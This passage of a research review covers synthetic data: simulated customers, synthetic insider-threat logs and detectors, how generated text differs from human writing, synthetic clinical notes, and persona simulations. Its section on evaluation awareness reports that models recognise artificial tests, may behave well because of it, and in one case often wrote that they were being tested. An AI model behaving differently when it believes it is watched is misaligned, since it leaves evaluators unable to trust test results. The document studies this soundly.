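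A judge could still tell MIMESIS's conversations from real ones about 89% of the time. For testing an agent, this may matter less than whether the simulated customers are as difficult as real ones. Phan and colleagues also found that agents trained with MIMESIS did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested on nine unfamiliar simulators. They did not test these agents with people.

### Models that recognise a test

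In safety testing, the model may notice that the situation is artificial, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a tester gives the model access to an invented company's emails to see whether it will leak a secret. If the model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason, the result is poor evidence of how it would behave in a real company.

According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the most advanced models can often tell tests from real use, but the measured rate depends on the method. Which model wrote the examples of real use accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores and could change which models seemed most aware of being tested. A question that revealed this awareness well in one model could do little better than chance with another.

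*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same ability inside six models. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7 for all six (guessing would give 0.5). The classifier may have relied on differences in style or format, so this doesn't prove that the models behave differently when tested. But some models also write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. One advanced model did this so often that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.

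Simulated users may make it easier for an AI system to recognise that it is being tested. A customer who writes in polished paragraphs and never loses patience could be a clue. Better simulators might remove that clue, but an invented company or a conveniently placed secret could still reveal the test.

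## How are records simulated when the real ones cannot be had?

An insider threat is a danger from someone with legitimate access to an organisation, such as an engineer who copies confidential designs before joining a competitor. Software might detect such people from records of logins, emails and file copies, but its developers need records in which they know who did what. Organisations rarely release real records because they contain confidential and personal information. Greitzer and Ferryman point out that even inside an organisation, nobody knows how many malicious insiders there are.

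Researchers simulate records of both a workforce's ordinary activity and the harmful acts hidden in it. They have generated these records with statistical rules, language-model agents that play employees, and rule-driven engines that use a language model only to write the text. All three methods label the harmful records automatically, but it is much harder to show that the simulated records resemble those of a real company.

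### Statistical rules in the CERT data set

The most widely used simulated records come from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT data set, first released in 2013. *Bridging the Gap* describes how Glasser and Lindauer generated it for a US defence research programme. Their program first creates a workforce, with an organisation chart, friendships, computers and personality scores. It then gives each employee habits, such as a usual start time, varies them slightly from day to day over 500 days, and writes the resulting log entries.

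*Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*, the documentation for one version, lists many of the rules. For example, an employee's job determines how many emails they send, and their extroversion score determines how many friends they have. Some rules form chains. If a team suffers layoffs, the remaining members become less satisfied with their jobs, which makes them less punctual.

Counter-intelligence experts helped write the threat scenarios. In one, an employee whose group has lost many members becomes angry and uploads company documents to Dropbox. The program turns this story into log entries in which colleagues disappear from the staff directory, the employee's working hours become irregular, and the uploads appear. It records which entries belong to the scenario, so the labels are correct by construction.

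The text is much less convincing. The program filled early emails with random words from Wikipedia articles on a chosen topic, and later emails with whole sentences from them. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an email that jumps from the plot of the ballet *Sylvia* to the date of its piano arrangement.

Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the program's settings ad hoc. They warn that simulated data are realistic only in the ways their designers specified and tested. For instance, other researchers noticed that the early data lacked statistical patterns common in real social networks. Glasser and Lindauer adjusted the simulated friendships until three of these patterns appeared, but the organisation chart also influenced who emailed whom, and the patterns disappeared from the email network.

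The simulated data also included some deliberate inconsistencies to imitate faulty monitoring. The real data that the programme later used was much messier, and in different ways.

A researcher can use the simulated logs to check whether a detector finds the 0.1% of employees who use USB drives most, because the logs record USB use. But the researcher can't learn from them whether heavy users of USB drives are more likely to be thieves, because the designers decided how the simulated thieves behave.

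### Employees played by agents in Chimera

In Chimera, Yu and colleagues used language-model agents to simulate a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution. Each simulation had 20 employees and covered a month. Every employee has a role, a personality and an isolated virtual computer. One agent plans the employee's day, and another carries out the tasks with a web browser, a command line and file tools. Employees also hold meetings and email one another, and the system revises their schedules after these conversations.

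Some employees are assigned one of 15 attacks, based on real incidents, to carry out around their normal duties. Software records everyone's logins, emails, browsing and file use, along with network traffic and low-level system activity. The log entries therefore come from actions on working computers, whereas the CERT program writes its entries directly.

The labels are less certain than CERT's because they come from the attack schedule, and an agent may fail to carry out a scheduled attack. When Gemini 2.0 Flash played the employees, it failed 22.5% of small tasks on the first attempt, mostly by using tools incorrectly. If an agent failed at a theft in this way, the log could contain a labelled theft in which nothing left the company.

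Normal behaviour in the simulated records also depends on which model simulates the employees. With the same prompts, the average working day ended at 19:48 with GPT-4o and at 22:47 with DeepSeek V3, whose agents kept revising documents without agreeing that the work was finished. GPT-4o's employees also communicated at least seven times as much as those of the other two models. A detector trained to treat late work as suspicious would perform differently depending on the model, for reasons unrelated to real offices.

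Five security experts rated the realism of 100 log entries from each data set on a scale from 1 to 5. Chimera averaged 4.20, CERT 1.78, and a third data set, TWOS, 4.25. TWOS contains the activity of real people, but they were six teams of students working around the clock in a five-day competition, and the organisers masked details in their emails. The ratings are good evidence that Chimera's entries are more believable than CERT's, but the comparison included no real company's records. As with survey answers, judging single entries also can't show whether the overall pattern is realistic.

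Yu and colleagues then tested four detectors. They measured recall, the share of real attacks that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The detectors' F1 scores average 0.76 on Chimera and 0.93 on CERT in the detailed results, although the paper's abstract gives 0.83 and 0.99. Chimera is therefore harder, but that does not show that it is realistic.

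The detectors did badly when Yu and colleagues trained them on one data set and tested them on the other. After training on CERT, three of the four flagged every case in Chimera as an attack, so their precision was 30%, the share of test cases that were attacks. After training on Chimera, one detector scored between 0.74 and 0.80 on CERT, while the others scored between 0.32 and 0.64. Yu and colleagues conclude that training on Chimera generalises better, but most of the support comes from one detector, and both data sets are simulated.

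### Facts fixed by an engine in OrgForge-IT

Rule-driven engines are meant to combine the certainty of CERT's labels with the readability of Chimera's text. In the OrgForge engine, language models propose activities for each department every morning. A program rejects impossible proposals, such as a meeting with someone who doesn't exist, then carries out the rest and records them in an event log. A language model then writes messages and reports from the logged facts, and the program never takes facts from that text.

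Flynt traces one incident through the company. On day 8, a database system called Redis fails. The program's records show that a customer, Acme, depends on Redis, so it makes Acme's support ticket urgent and triggers a complaint by email. The failure spans three calendar days, and Acme's contract gives a 2% credit on its monthly fee of \$5,000 for each day after the first:

$$\$5{,}000\times0.02\times2=\$200$$

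The same \$200 appears on Acme's invoice. Customers who don't use Redis send no complaint, so a test can also check which customers should not have complained.

Flynt compared OrgForge's documents about ten incidents with documents that a language model wrote from a short brief. The model wrote each document separately in one condition and could see its earlier documents in the other. Flynt scored the documents for agreement, with 1 meaning complete agreement.

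| Method | Agreement between documents | Agreement with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| OrgForge | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Model sees earlier documents | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Model writes documents separately | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Giving the model the earlier documents made the later ones more consistent but no more accurate. If the model invented a cause for the failure in the first document, it repeated that cause in the later ones. A researcher who checked only whether the documents agreed would miss the error.

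The first column does not clearly favour either side, because Flynt calculated agreement differently for OrgForge and used about 20 of its documents per incident, compared with five for the other methods. And because the "facts" come from the simulator, OrgForge's documents could agree with them perfectly and still be unlike those of any real company.

The design also doesn't guarantee that every sentence is right. For example, when a model reviews a colleague's code, it writes a comment and separately fills in a verdict. The program uses only the verdict, so the comment could praise a change that is officially recorded as rejected.

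*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) adds three insiders to a simulated company. Jordan carelessly leaves a password in code, Tasha is disgruntled, and Jax steals data. Over 51 days, the company produces 2,904 records, and 106 of them show the insiders' harmful or suspicious behaviour. The labels are in a separate file that the detectors can't access.

The labels are most valuable where the logs are misleading. In one simulated case, Jax phones a colleague, Chris, and tricks him into giving access to his account. Seventeen minutes later, someone logs in to the account from an unfamiliar device while Chris keeps working as usual. When Flynt tested ten language models as detectors, all ten connected the call to the login, but eight still treated Chris as a suspect. A person labelling the logs by hand could make the same mistake, whereas the program's labels correctly identify Jax as responsible.

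The program also leaves clues that an ordinary log wouldn't contain. Every anomalous login by an insider has a field indicating that no related activity should follow it. When Jax moves stolen files out of the company, the record includes the day the theft began. Flynt added that date to help detectors connect events several days apart. All ten models pieced together the theft, but this is weak evidence that they could do so without the date.

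Flynt reports no comparison with real company records. Another approach still has the model write only the text, but takes the facts from real events. In *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs*, Seeth, Tavares and Schuster (2026) used three language models to turn real records of traffic fines into police reports.

Two annotators checked whether 60 of the reports described all the events in the right order, and 95% of their ratings were positive. They disagreed about six reports and never both rated the same report wrong, so the true error rate is uncertain. This method gives a realistic sequence of events, but it requires real records, which insider-threat researchers usually lack.

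### Shortcuts learned from templates

Templates give researchers control as well as correct labels. A researcher can change one detail, such as the hour of a login, and keep the rest the same to see whether a detector's output changes. But even a large set of documents made from templates can contain very little variety.

Suppose a researcher wants to train a detector of fraudulent emails and writes this template: "Dear NAME, your TEAM account closes on DATE. Confirm your password at SITE or call NUMBER." With ten fillers for each of the five slots, a program can produce 100,000 different emails, but they all have the same structure. If the harmless emails never contain the words "confirm your password", a detector can score 100% by searching for that phrase.

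The 100,000 emails all contain the same phrase, so they give the researcher, in effect, one example of what fraud looks like. Holding back 20,000 of them for testing wouldn't reveal the problem, because the detector could pass the test by recognizing the phrase and still miss a fraudulent email that began "Please sign in again to keep your files".

The CERT data have a similar weakness. They contain few distinct threats, because Glasser and Lindauer wrote each threat scenario individually and extended the program by hand to produce it. One version has 70 insiders, but they follow only a handful of scenarios. A detector that finds all 70 may have learned those scenarios and could fail on a new one.

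A better test holds back whole templates or scenarios, as the generator of Portuguese legal messages does with its stored phrases. Even then, the templates may share patterns because the same person or program wrote them, so a test on data from an independent source is stronger.

Designers can also make shortcuts less useful by adding harmless records that resemble attacks. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) combines 74 expert-written attack templates with emails and files that a program assembles from model-written templates. It also includes innocent cases of late-night work, failed logins, bulk file copying and business trips. A business trip produces a login from a foreign address on an unfamiliar device, just as a stolen password might.

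Amouyal and colleagues gave AI agents an alert about a possible attack and asked them to list the addresses and websites involved. Across five agent designs, recall was 0.82 to 0.88, but precision was only 0.61 to 0.72. They tested one design with three times as many innocent look-alikes, and its precision fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The agent may have been good at ruling out look-alikes, or it may have encountered few of them because the alert already named the employee to investigate.

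The wording of the prompt can change some of a detector's scores even when the records stay the same. Flynt rewrote the instructions to four of the OrgForge-IT detectors in a conversational style and left out the official list of behaviours. The detectors' overall scores for identifying insiders did not change, but none received credit for piecing together Jax's theft, although all four had with the official instructions.

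The main cause was the scoring program, which accepted only exact labels. One model correctly described "archive creation and exfiltration", but the official label was "host data hoarding". Claude Opus 4.6 named Chris as the victim of the phone call, yet the program recorded that the model had not detected the call. The experiment shows that requiring fixed wording can make the same reasoning look like success or failure. It changed the instructions and not the records, so it doesn't measure how much detectors rely on stock phrases in documents.

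### Base rates and false alarms

The designer of a simulation also chooses the base rate, which is the share of cases that are really harmful. This choice can change a detector's apparent quality more than any improvement to the detector. If $p$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of innocent cases that trigger a false alarm, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

Take a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and apply it to 100,000 cases.

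| Base rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (Chimera's test cases) | 27,000 | 700 | 97% |
| 7% (employees in CERT version 4.2) | 6,300 | 930 | 87% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.125% (employees in CERT version 6.2) | 113 | 999 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row. At a base rate of 30%, an investigator could trust nearly every alert, but at one in 10,000, more than 99% of alerts would be for innocent people.

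The two CERT rows use insider rates that the dataset's designers chose for two of its versions. Version 4.2 has 70 insiders among 1,000 employees, and its documentation calls the amount of threat activity "unrealistically high". Version 6.2 has five among 4,000. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies that used the data and found that nearly half relied on version 4.2, while less than a quarter used version 6.2. They argue that this has inflated published results. The detector in the table would have an F1 score of 0.89 at version 4.2's base rate and 0.18 at version 6.2's.

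A high base rate can still be useful because it provides more simulated insiders from which to estimate recall. Version 6.2 has only five, so missing one lowers recall by 20 percentage points, and the estimate is very rough. Researchers could estimate recall from many simulated insiders and the false-alarm rate from innocent employees, then use the formula to calculate precision at several plausible base rates, which is sensible when the real one is unknown. Readers cannot do this calculation themselves if a paper reports only F1.

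False alarms should also be measured separately because models with the same final score can differ widely in how many innocent people they flag earlier. In Flynt's test, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 score of 0.80 for their final verdicts. But in a first check, on records from before the insiders did anything wrong, DeepSeek flagged one of 48 innocent employees, while Llama flagged 39, so a company using Llama would have had to investigate most of its staff.

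The calculation requires an accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate, which is what simulated records are worst at providing. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a detector with 90% recall needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.009% for half its alerts to be correct. Its success then depends on how it handles the most unusual things innocent people do, such as copying thousands of photographs at midnight for a colleague's retirement party. A program generates such events only if a designer thought of them, and an agent may produce oddities that people wouldn't.

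In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues insert fictional threats into records of real users' activity. They script the threats like episodes of a crime series and convert them into log entries. The designer still chooses how common the threats are, but any false alarms come from real people's behaviour. The method requires access to private records, and some labels could be wrong because the real users might include an insider nobody has caught. A detector that flagged that person would be marked wrong.

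## How does generated text differ from what people write?

A single generated document may read just like human writing, but differences become clear when researchers count words and phrases or compare many documents.

### Length, grammar and stock phrases

Chatbots usually write more than people do. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) used 12 language models to answer questions from a set of about 15,000 that people had already answered. The models' answers averaged 243 tokens, compared with 79 for the human answers. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) asked 240 people and four versions of ChatGPT for an essay of at least 250 words. The people averaged about 273 words, and the ChatGPT versions' averages ranged from 350 to 543.

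*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) compares the grammar of opening paragraphs from The New York Times with that of versions six models wrote from the headlines and the first three words. The models were older than the articles, so they could not have been trained on them. Journalists and models used particular constructions at somewhat different rates, but with so many constructions to compare, none of these differences was statistically significant.

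Twelve journalists differed more from one another in their grammar than from a model, and the six models differed very little from one another. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that a model's grammar is like an average of many people's. A hundred generated articles would therefore be less varied than articles by a hundred journalists, even though each one may closely resemble a journalist's work.

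Generated text also repeats more phrases and uses fewer different words. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared eight million words by various models with eight million by people. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the generated text and 870 times in the human text. The generated text contained 46,260 different words, and the human text contained 122,758. Massaro did not match the collections by subject, which may explain some of the gap in vocabulary.

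### Variety within one text and across many

A common measure of varied vocabulary is the type-token ratio:

$$\frac{\text{number of different words}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite documents from eight collections, ranging from forum posts to scientific papers. In every collection, the rewritten documents had a higher average ratio of different words to total words than the originals. For example, "The dog chased the cat" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8.

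Most earlier studies found the opposite, according to *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025). The models' age may be one reason, since Kendro and colleagues note that older versions of ChatGPT often had less varied vocabulary than people and newer ones more. Text length may be another, because the ratio of different words to total words falls as a text gets longer and common words repeat. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) reports that most models writing in Hindi used more different words than people but had lower ratios, a pattern that longer texts would produce.

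Kendro and colleagues controlled for text length by counting the different words in every stretch of 50 words and averaging the counts. People averaged about 38, and the ChatGPT versions averaged 41 to 45. Length can't fully explain Huang and colleagues' result either, because in two of their collections the rewritten documents were slightly longer than the originals.

A single text from a recent model often has a more varied vocabulary than a human one, yet Massaro's generated collection had far fewer different words. To see how both can be true, suppose three people each write a six-word review of a café, and a model writes three more.

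| Review | Different words in this review | Different words so far |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: good soup, good bread, good price | 4 | 4 |
| Person 2: waiter rude, waiter slow, waiter gone | 4 | 8 |
| Person 3: cold chips, cold tea, cold room | 4 | 12 |
| Model 1: delicious food, attentive staff, cosy atmosphere | 6 | 6 |
| Model 2: attentive staff, delicious food, welcoming atmosphere | 6 | 7 |
| Model 3: cosy atmosphere, delicious desserts, attentive staff | 6 | 8 |

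Each generated review has a ratio of 1, compared with 0.67 for each human review. But the model uses nearly the same words every time, so its three reviews contain only 8 different words in total, while the human reviews contain 12.

Heaps' law describes how vocabulary grows as a collection gets larger:

$$V(n)=K\,n^{\beta}$$

Here $V$ is the number of different words among the first $n$ words, $K$ sets the starting level, and $\beta$ determines how quickly new words keep appearing. Schaffelder and Gatt's human answers had a $K$ of 12.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.618. For GPT-4o, the figures were 21.0 and 0.557. The fitted curves give these vocabularies:

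| Words in the collection | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,700 | 3,500 |
| 100,000 | 15,400 | 12,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 63,700 | 45,800 |

The generated curve starts higher, and the human curve overtakes it at about 4,700 words, although the fit is unreliable for such short texts. All 12 models had a lower $\beta$ than people.

Huang and colleagues found that generated text mainly lacks rare words. Their model used the 2,000 most common words more evenly than people do, but beyond those, word frequency fell faster than in human text. On the curves they fitted to one set of forum answers, the 20,000th most common word is about 45 times rarer than the 2,000th in the human text and 71 times rarer in the generated text.

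Using several models can restore some of this variety. Each of the six models in the newspaper study used about half as many different dictionary entries as the journalists, but a sample of the same size drawn from all six contained more than the journalists' writing did.

### Range of subjects

Generated texts may also cover a narrower range of subjects, depending on how much the prompt specifies. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 generated ones on the same topics, using embeddings to measure how far apart the essays were. The average distance between two essays in meaning was 0.82 for both groups, but the average distance in style was 0.35 for the human essays and 0.09 for the generated ones. The generated essays could differ in meaning because the prompts supplied the topics, even though the models wrote them all in much the same style.

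When a model has to choose the content, its output can be less varied than what people write. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) had models write maths problems and comment on students' essays. About 81% of the generated problems required the student to compute something, compared with 49% of those written by people. Corrections made up 56% of the models' comments on essays and 25% of the human ones. A researcher could specify a wider mixture in the prompt, but would first have to notice what is missing.

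### Synthetic health records

Mental health records are especially hard to share because a patient's story may identify them even without a name. For *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) generated a collection of records that researchers could study freely. They created 12,960 patient profiles by combining two ages and two genders with a few options each for sexuality, ethnicity, diagnosis, medication, risks and past treatment. Two small models, one from the Llama family and one from Mistral, each wrote four documents per patient: an initial assessment, correspondence with a GP, a referral and a care plan.

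The team analysed the grammar of 192 of these documents and found that the models distinguished well between the four types. In care plans, 83% to 89% of clauses described actions, such as monitoring symptoms, compared with 61% to 67% in the other documents. Assessments and referrals had more clauses about what the patient is or has. Clinicians would expect these differences, but the team did not run the same analysis on real records, so it can't say how close the percentages are to those in real documents.

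A professor of mental health nursing on the team read the same sample and found the structure and terminology mostly convincing, but many details wrong. Some referrals to fellow professionals included a textbook-style explanation of a common type of antidepressant. Llama sometimes confused the conditions for detaining a patient under two sections of Britain's Mental Health Act. The models also sometimes recommended valproate for women of child-bearing age, although doctors should generally avoid prescribing it to them because of the harm it can cause.

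Because the patients differed only in the listed characteristics, the team could also test for bias. There were 25 mentions of marijuana in Llama's documents about White British patients and 1,189 in those about Afro-Caribbean patients. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean patients, so the rate per patient was about 24 times as high. For Mistral, the rate was about 1.5 times as high. A program trained on the Llama documents could learn to associate ethnicity with drug use, even though nothing in the patients' descriptions justified the link.

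*A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at NHS England built records that follow a patient through a whole hospital stay. A program first generates patients whose demographics match the UK population. GPT-4o then outlines each stay as a series of dated events and writes a note for each one. A further prompt has the model check the note against the events and correct it.

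GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy when it was left to fill in the medical details. The team corrected this by drawing allergies at random according to national rates and putting the result in the prompt. Clinicians who read early versions found the notes too wordy and noticed that some types were missing. The team added the missing types and gave each simulated staff member a writing style, such as bullet points or terse abbreviations, and their own rate of typing errors. A surgeon who reviewed synthetic operation notes for *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures* found them satisfactory, but also wordy and lacking in variation.

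The released NHS collection covers 70 patients, with 20 to 50 notes each. Clinicians helped improve the method but did not check these notes. The team plans another version that clinicians will review. Poulett and colleagues suggest using the records to test software, such as tools that summarise a hospital stay. Unreviewed notes may be good enough to show whether such a tool can handle abbreviations and typing errors. Training a tool that recommends drugs would require much more reliable notes, because the tool could learn any mistakes in them. Sharoff and colleagues think that models will need further training on real records to produce realistic ones, so someone must still have access to private data.

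### Training on synthetic text and testing on real text

Synthetic text can differ from human writing and still be useful for training. Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, wanted models that could work out from a clinical letter how often an epilepsy patient had seizures. They had GPT-5 write 15,099 letters by combining ten anonymised letters with 500 descriptions of seizure frequency. Smaller models trained only on these synthetic letters reached F1 scores of up to 0.86 on 300 real letters with broad frequency categories, and 0.79 with finer ones.

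Gan and colleagues report that training on synthetic letters works as well as training on real ones, or better. But they had only 1,481 real letters for training, about a tenth of the number of synthetic ones, and the synthetic letters came with explanations of each answer. The result shows that plentiful, well-labelled synthetic letters can make up for a shortage of real ones, but not that one synthetic letter is as useful as one real letter.

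Three other studies tested related uses. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) trained software to find names and other identifying details in Dutch medical notes. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, trained a model to assign diagnosis codes, and *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026) did the same for procedure codes. All the scores in the table are from tests on real notes.

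| Task | Measure | Real training text | Synthetic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying details, hospital notes | Recall | 98.9% | 96.1% | – |
| Identifying details, general-practice notes | Recall | 87.0% | 90.3% | – |
| Diagnosis codes, all | F1 | 0.564 | – | 0.570 |
| Diagnosis codes, rare | F1 | 0.036 | – | 0.104 |
| Procedure codes, 100 real notes | F1 | 0.048 | – | 0.098 |

The first two rows show that real data are not always better. Software trained on real hospital notes did worse on notes from a general practice than software trained on synthetic notes. However, the software trained on synthetic notes was less accurate in both settings at identifying what kind of detail it had found. In the last row, adding synthetic notes doubled the score, but only to 0.098, which is still far too low for practical use.

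Synthetic text adds little when real text is plentiful. In *RadAnnotate* (2026), models trained only on synthetic radiology reports usually came within one or two F1 points of those trained on real reports. But adding synthetic reports to the full set of real ones slightly reduced performance on three of the four types of finding.

To test the effect on language models, Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama models on different sets of answers, then measured their perplexity on human answers they had not seen. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so a lower figure means better predictions.

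| Fine-tuning data | Small Llama | Medium Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Answers from Llama alone | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Answers from four models | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Human answers | 4.3 | 3.7 |

The small model got worse at predicting human text after training on its own answers, while training on answers from four models improved both the small and the larger model. Schaffelder and Gatt attribute the difference to diversity. But when the answers came from a single model, it was always a Llama model, so the benefit could also come from learning from unfamiliar models. Training Llama on the answers of one other model would help separate the two explanations.

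### Rare cases and varied prompts

Generated text tends to leave out rare things, but in the table of medical tasks, synthetic notes nearly tripled the F1 score for rare diagnoses (those with only ten examples in the data). This is probably because Liu and colleagues had models rephrase real notes, so each new note kept a real patient's diagnosis. Models that invent patients from scratch tend to produce typical ones, a weakness that Poulett and colleagues acknowledge in their own records.

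Rephrasing also loses details. When one model rephrased long notes whole, it kept only 31% of the original facts. Splitting the notes into pieces of about 150 words raised this to 79%, but also slightly increased the share of statements that the originals didn't support. These figures come from a small sample checked by another language model. Rephrased notes also lack the privacy protection that is often the reason for using synthetic data.

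Changing the prompt is an easy way to vary generated text, but it may change only the style. When Liu and colleagues varied the prompt, for example by asking for simplified English, the wording of the generated notes changed a great deal, but models trained on them performed almost the same.

Changing the facts in the prompt seems to add more variety. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) gave a model a different author's biography for each piece of fiction, as part of a more detailed prompt. The average similarity between texts fell from 0.68 to 0.58. Texts from the same biography had a similarity of 0.71, so much of the variety came from using many biographies. The generated texts were then more varied than human texts in the same genre, so they still didn't match human writing.

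*Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (Lehmann and Werthebach, 2026) applies the same idea to German hospital letters. A program draws up to about 50 characteristics of each patient at random before a model writes the letter. The program is designed to include rare illnesses and awkward cases, such as a patient who shares a name with a disease. Because the program selects these cases, the model can't replace them with typical ones. Training on these letters can produce better software for removing personal details than training on the few public examples alone.

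### Repeated training on generated text

Losses can build up when each new model learns from the previous one's output, a process often called model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that rare words and events (the tails of the distribution) disappear first. Suppose a symptom appears in one in 1,000 records. A generated set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of leaving it out. If it does, a model that learned about illness only from that set would never have seen the symptom, and would probably leave it out of its own records too.

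Liu and colleagues saw a milder loss when they had a model rephrase its own notes five times. Predictions of which patients would return to hospital stayed about as accurate, but diagnosis coding gradually got worse. They never retrained the model that did the rephrasing, so this was not a full test of collapse.

The severe losses occur when generated text replaces real text in each round. Later in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors no longer grew without limit when they kept the original data in the training set and added each round's output to it. The real records would still include the rare symptom, even if every generated set left it out.

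## Why do different simulations fail in the same ways?

Simulated voters, shoppers and patients share several faults. Their answers vary too little, members of a group resemble one another too closely, and experiments on them produce effects that are too large. Because these simulations have little in common except the language models that produce them, the faults probably come from how developers train the models and how researchers prompt them.

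The models share a type of error, too narrow a range of answers, more than they share particular wrong answers. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models for preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model quickly settled on a narrow set of answers, but these sets seldom matched. An explanation therefore has to account for narrow answers in nearly every model without assuming that all models favour the same ones.

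### Assistant training

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, is the main suspect for the narrow answers. Developers reward replies that raters prefer and penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If $r$ is the reward for an answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best the model can do is

$$p_{\text{new}}\propto p_{\text{base}}\,e^{r/\beta}$$

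Suppose a base model assigns a 55% probability to supporting a new bypass and 45% to opposing it. If supportive answers earn one extra point of reward and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds of support increase by a factor of 7.4, which raises its probability to about 90%. Hu and colleagues propose that this kind of training is why assistants concentrate on one answer.

The most direct test is to compare the base and assistant versions of the same model. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) did this for three pairs, using 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey. Each model first played respondents one at a time in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's answer options. Each model then directly estimated the percentage of people who chose each option. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better.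 An even spread over the options scored 0.271.

| | Playing respondents: base | Playing respondents: assistant | Estimating percentages: base | Estimating percentages: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The assistants had learned a lot about public opinion, since two of the three estimated the percentages better than their base versions did. They lost this accuracy when they played one person at a time. They also exaggerated the differences between social groups to about twice their size in the survey, while base models understated them by about 30%.

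The base models' advantage is modest, because their simulated respondents' answers were barely closer to the public's than an even spread across the options would be. The base models also received an interview transcript as their prompt, while the assistants received an instruction, which may explain part of the gap. Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat the test on the strongest models, because those companies don't release the base versions.

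Hu and colleagues used SimBench to compare base models with the assistants made from them. Post-training helped when people mostly agreed, but hurt once their disagreement reached the equivalent of a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. They estimate that assistants gained 6.5 points from following instructions better and lost 1.7 from giving narrower answers. But they used different methods to get answers from the base models and the assistants, which partly affects the comparison.

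Post-training can't fully explain these failures, because assistants differ. Park and colleagues found little variance compression when GPT-4o simulated people from demographics, but considerable compression with the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Grief-Albert and colleagues leave open how the narrowing happens. The assistant may be a single character that plays all the others, which would make those characters alike, or post-training may make every answer less random.

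### Typical members and stereotypes

A persona prompt can lead the model to work out what such a person would probably say. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested this with 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave two models each person's attributes, including personal values, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own.

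The attributes explained 19% of the variation in people's answers. In simulations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same attributes produced variation equal to 62% of the total variation in people's answers, and with GPT-5-mini the figure was 47%. Real people with the same profile disagree for reasons the profile leaves out, and the simulations mostly lacked this disagreement.

A model that gave exactly the average answer for each profile would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.19}$, or 0.44, with individual people's answers. Gemini's answers correlated 0.59 with the estimated averages and 0.28 with the individuals' answers. Multiplying 0.59 by 0.44 gives 0.26, so Gemini's 0.28 is about what we would expect if it had learned something about typical people and almost nothing else.

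People's answers also contain random error, which no persona could explain. But even if error made up half of the human variation, the attributes would explain only 38% of the rest, compared with about 70% of the variation within each model's answers.

Suchecki and Florès removed some attributes from the prompt to see which ones mattered. When they removed the most influential one, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. The models seem to rely on whichever available fact is closest in meaning to the question. For example, a model might base its answer about immigration almost entirely on a statement that the person values tradition.

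Simulated responses vary too little, and this also inflates standardised experimental effects. A standardised effect is the difference between conditions divided by the spread of responses, so a narrower spread makes it larger. In Park and colleagues' four experiments with clear human effects, the narrow spread accounted for 54% of the exaggeration (on a logarithmic scale) with demographic personas. The rest came from overly large differences between conditions.

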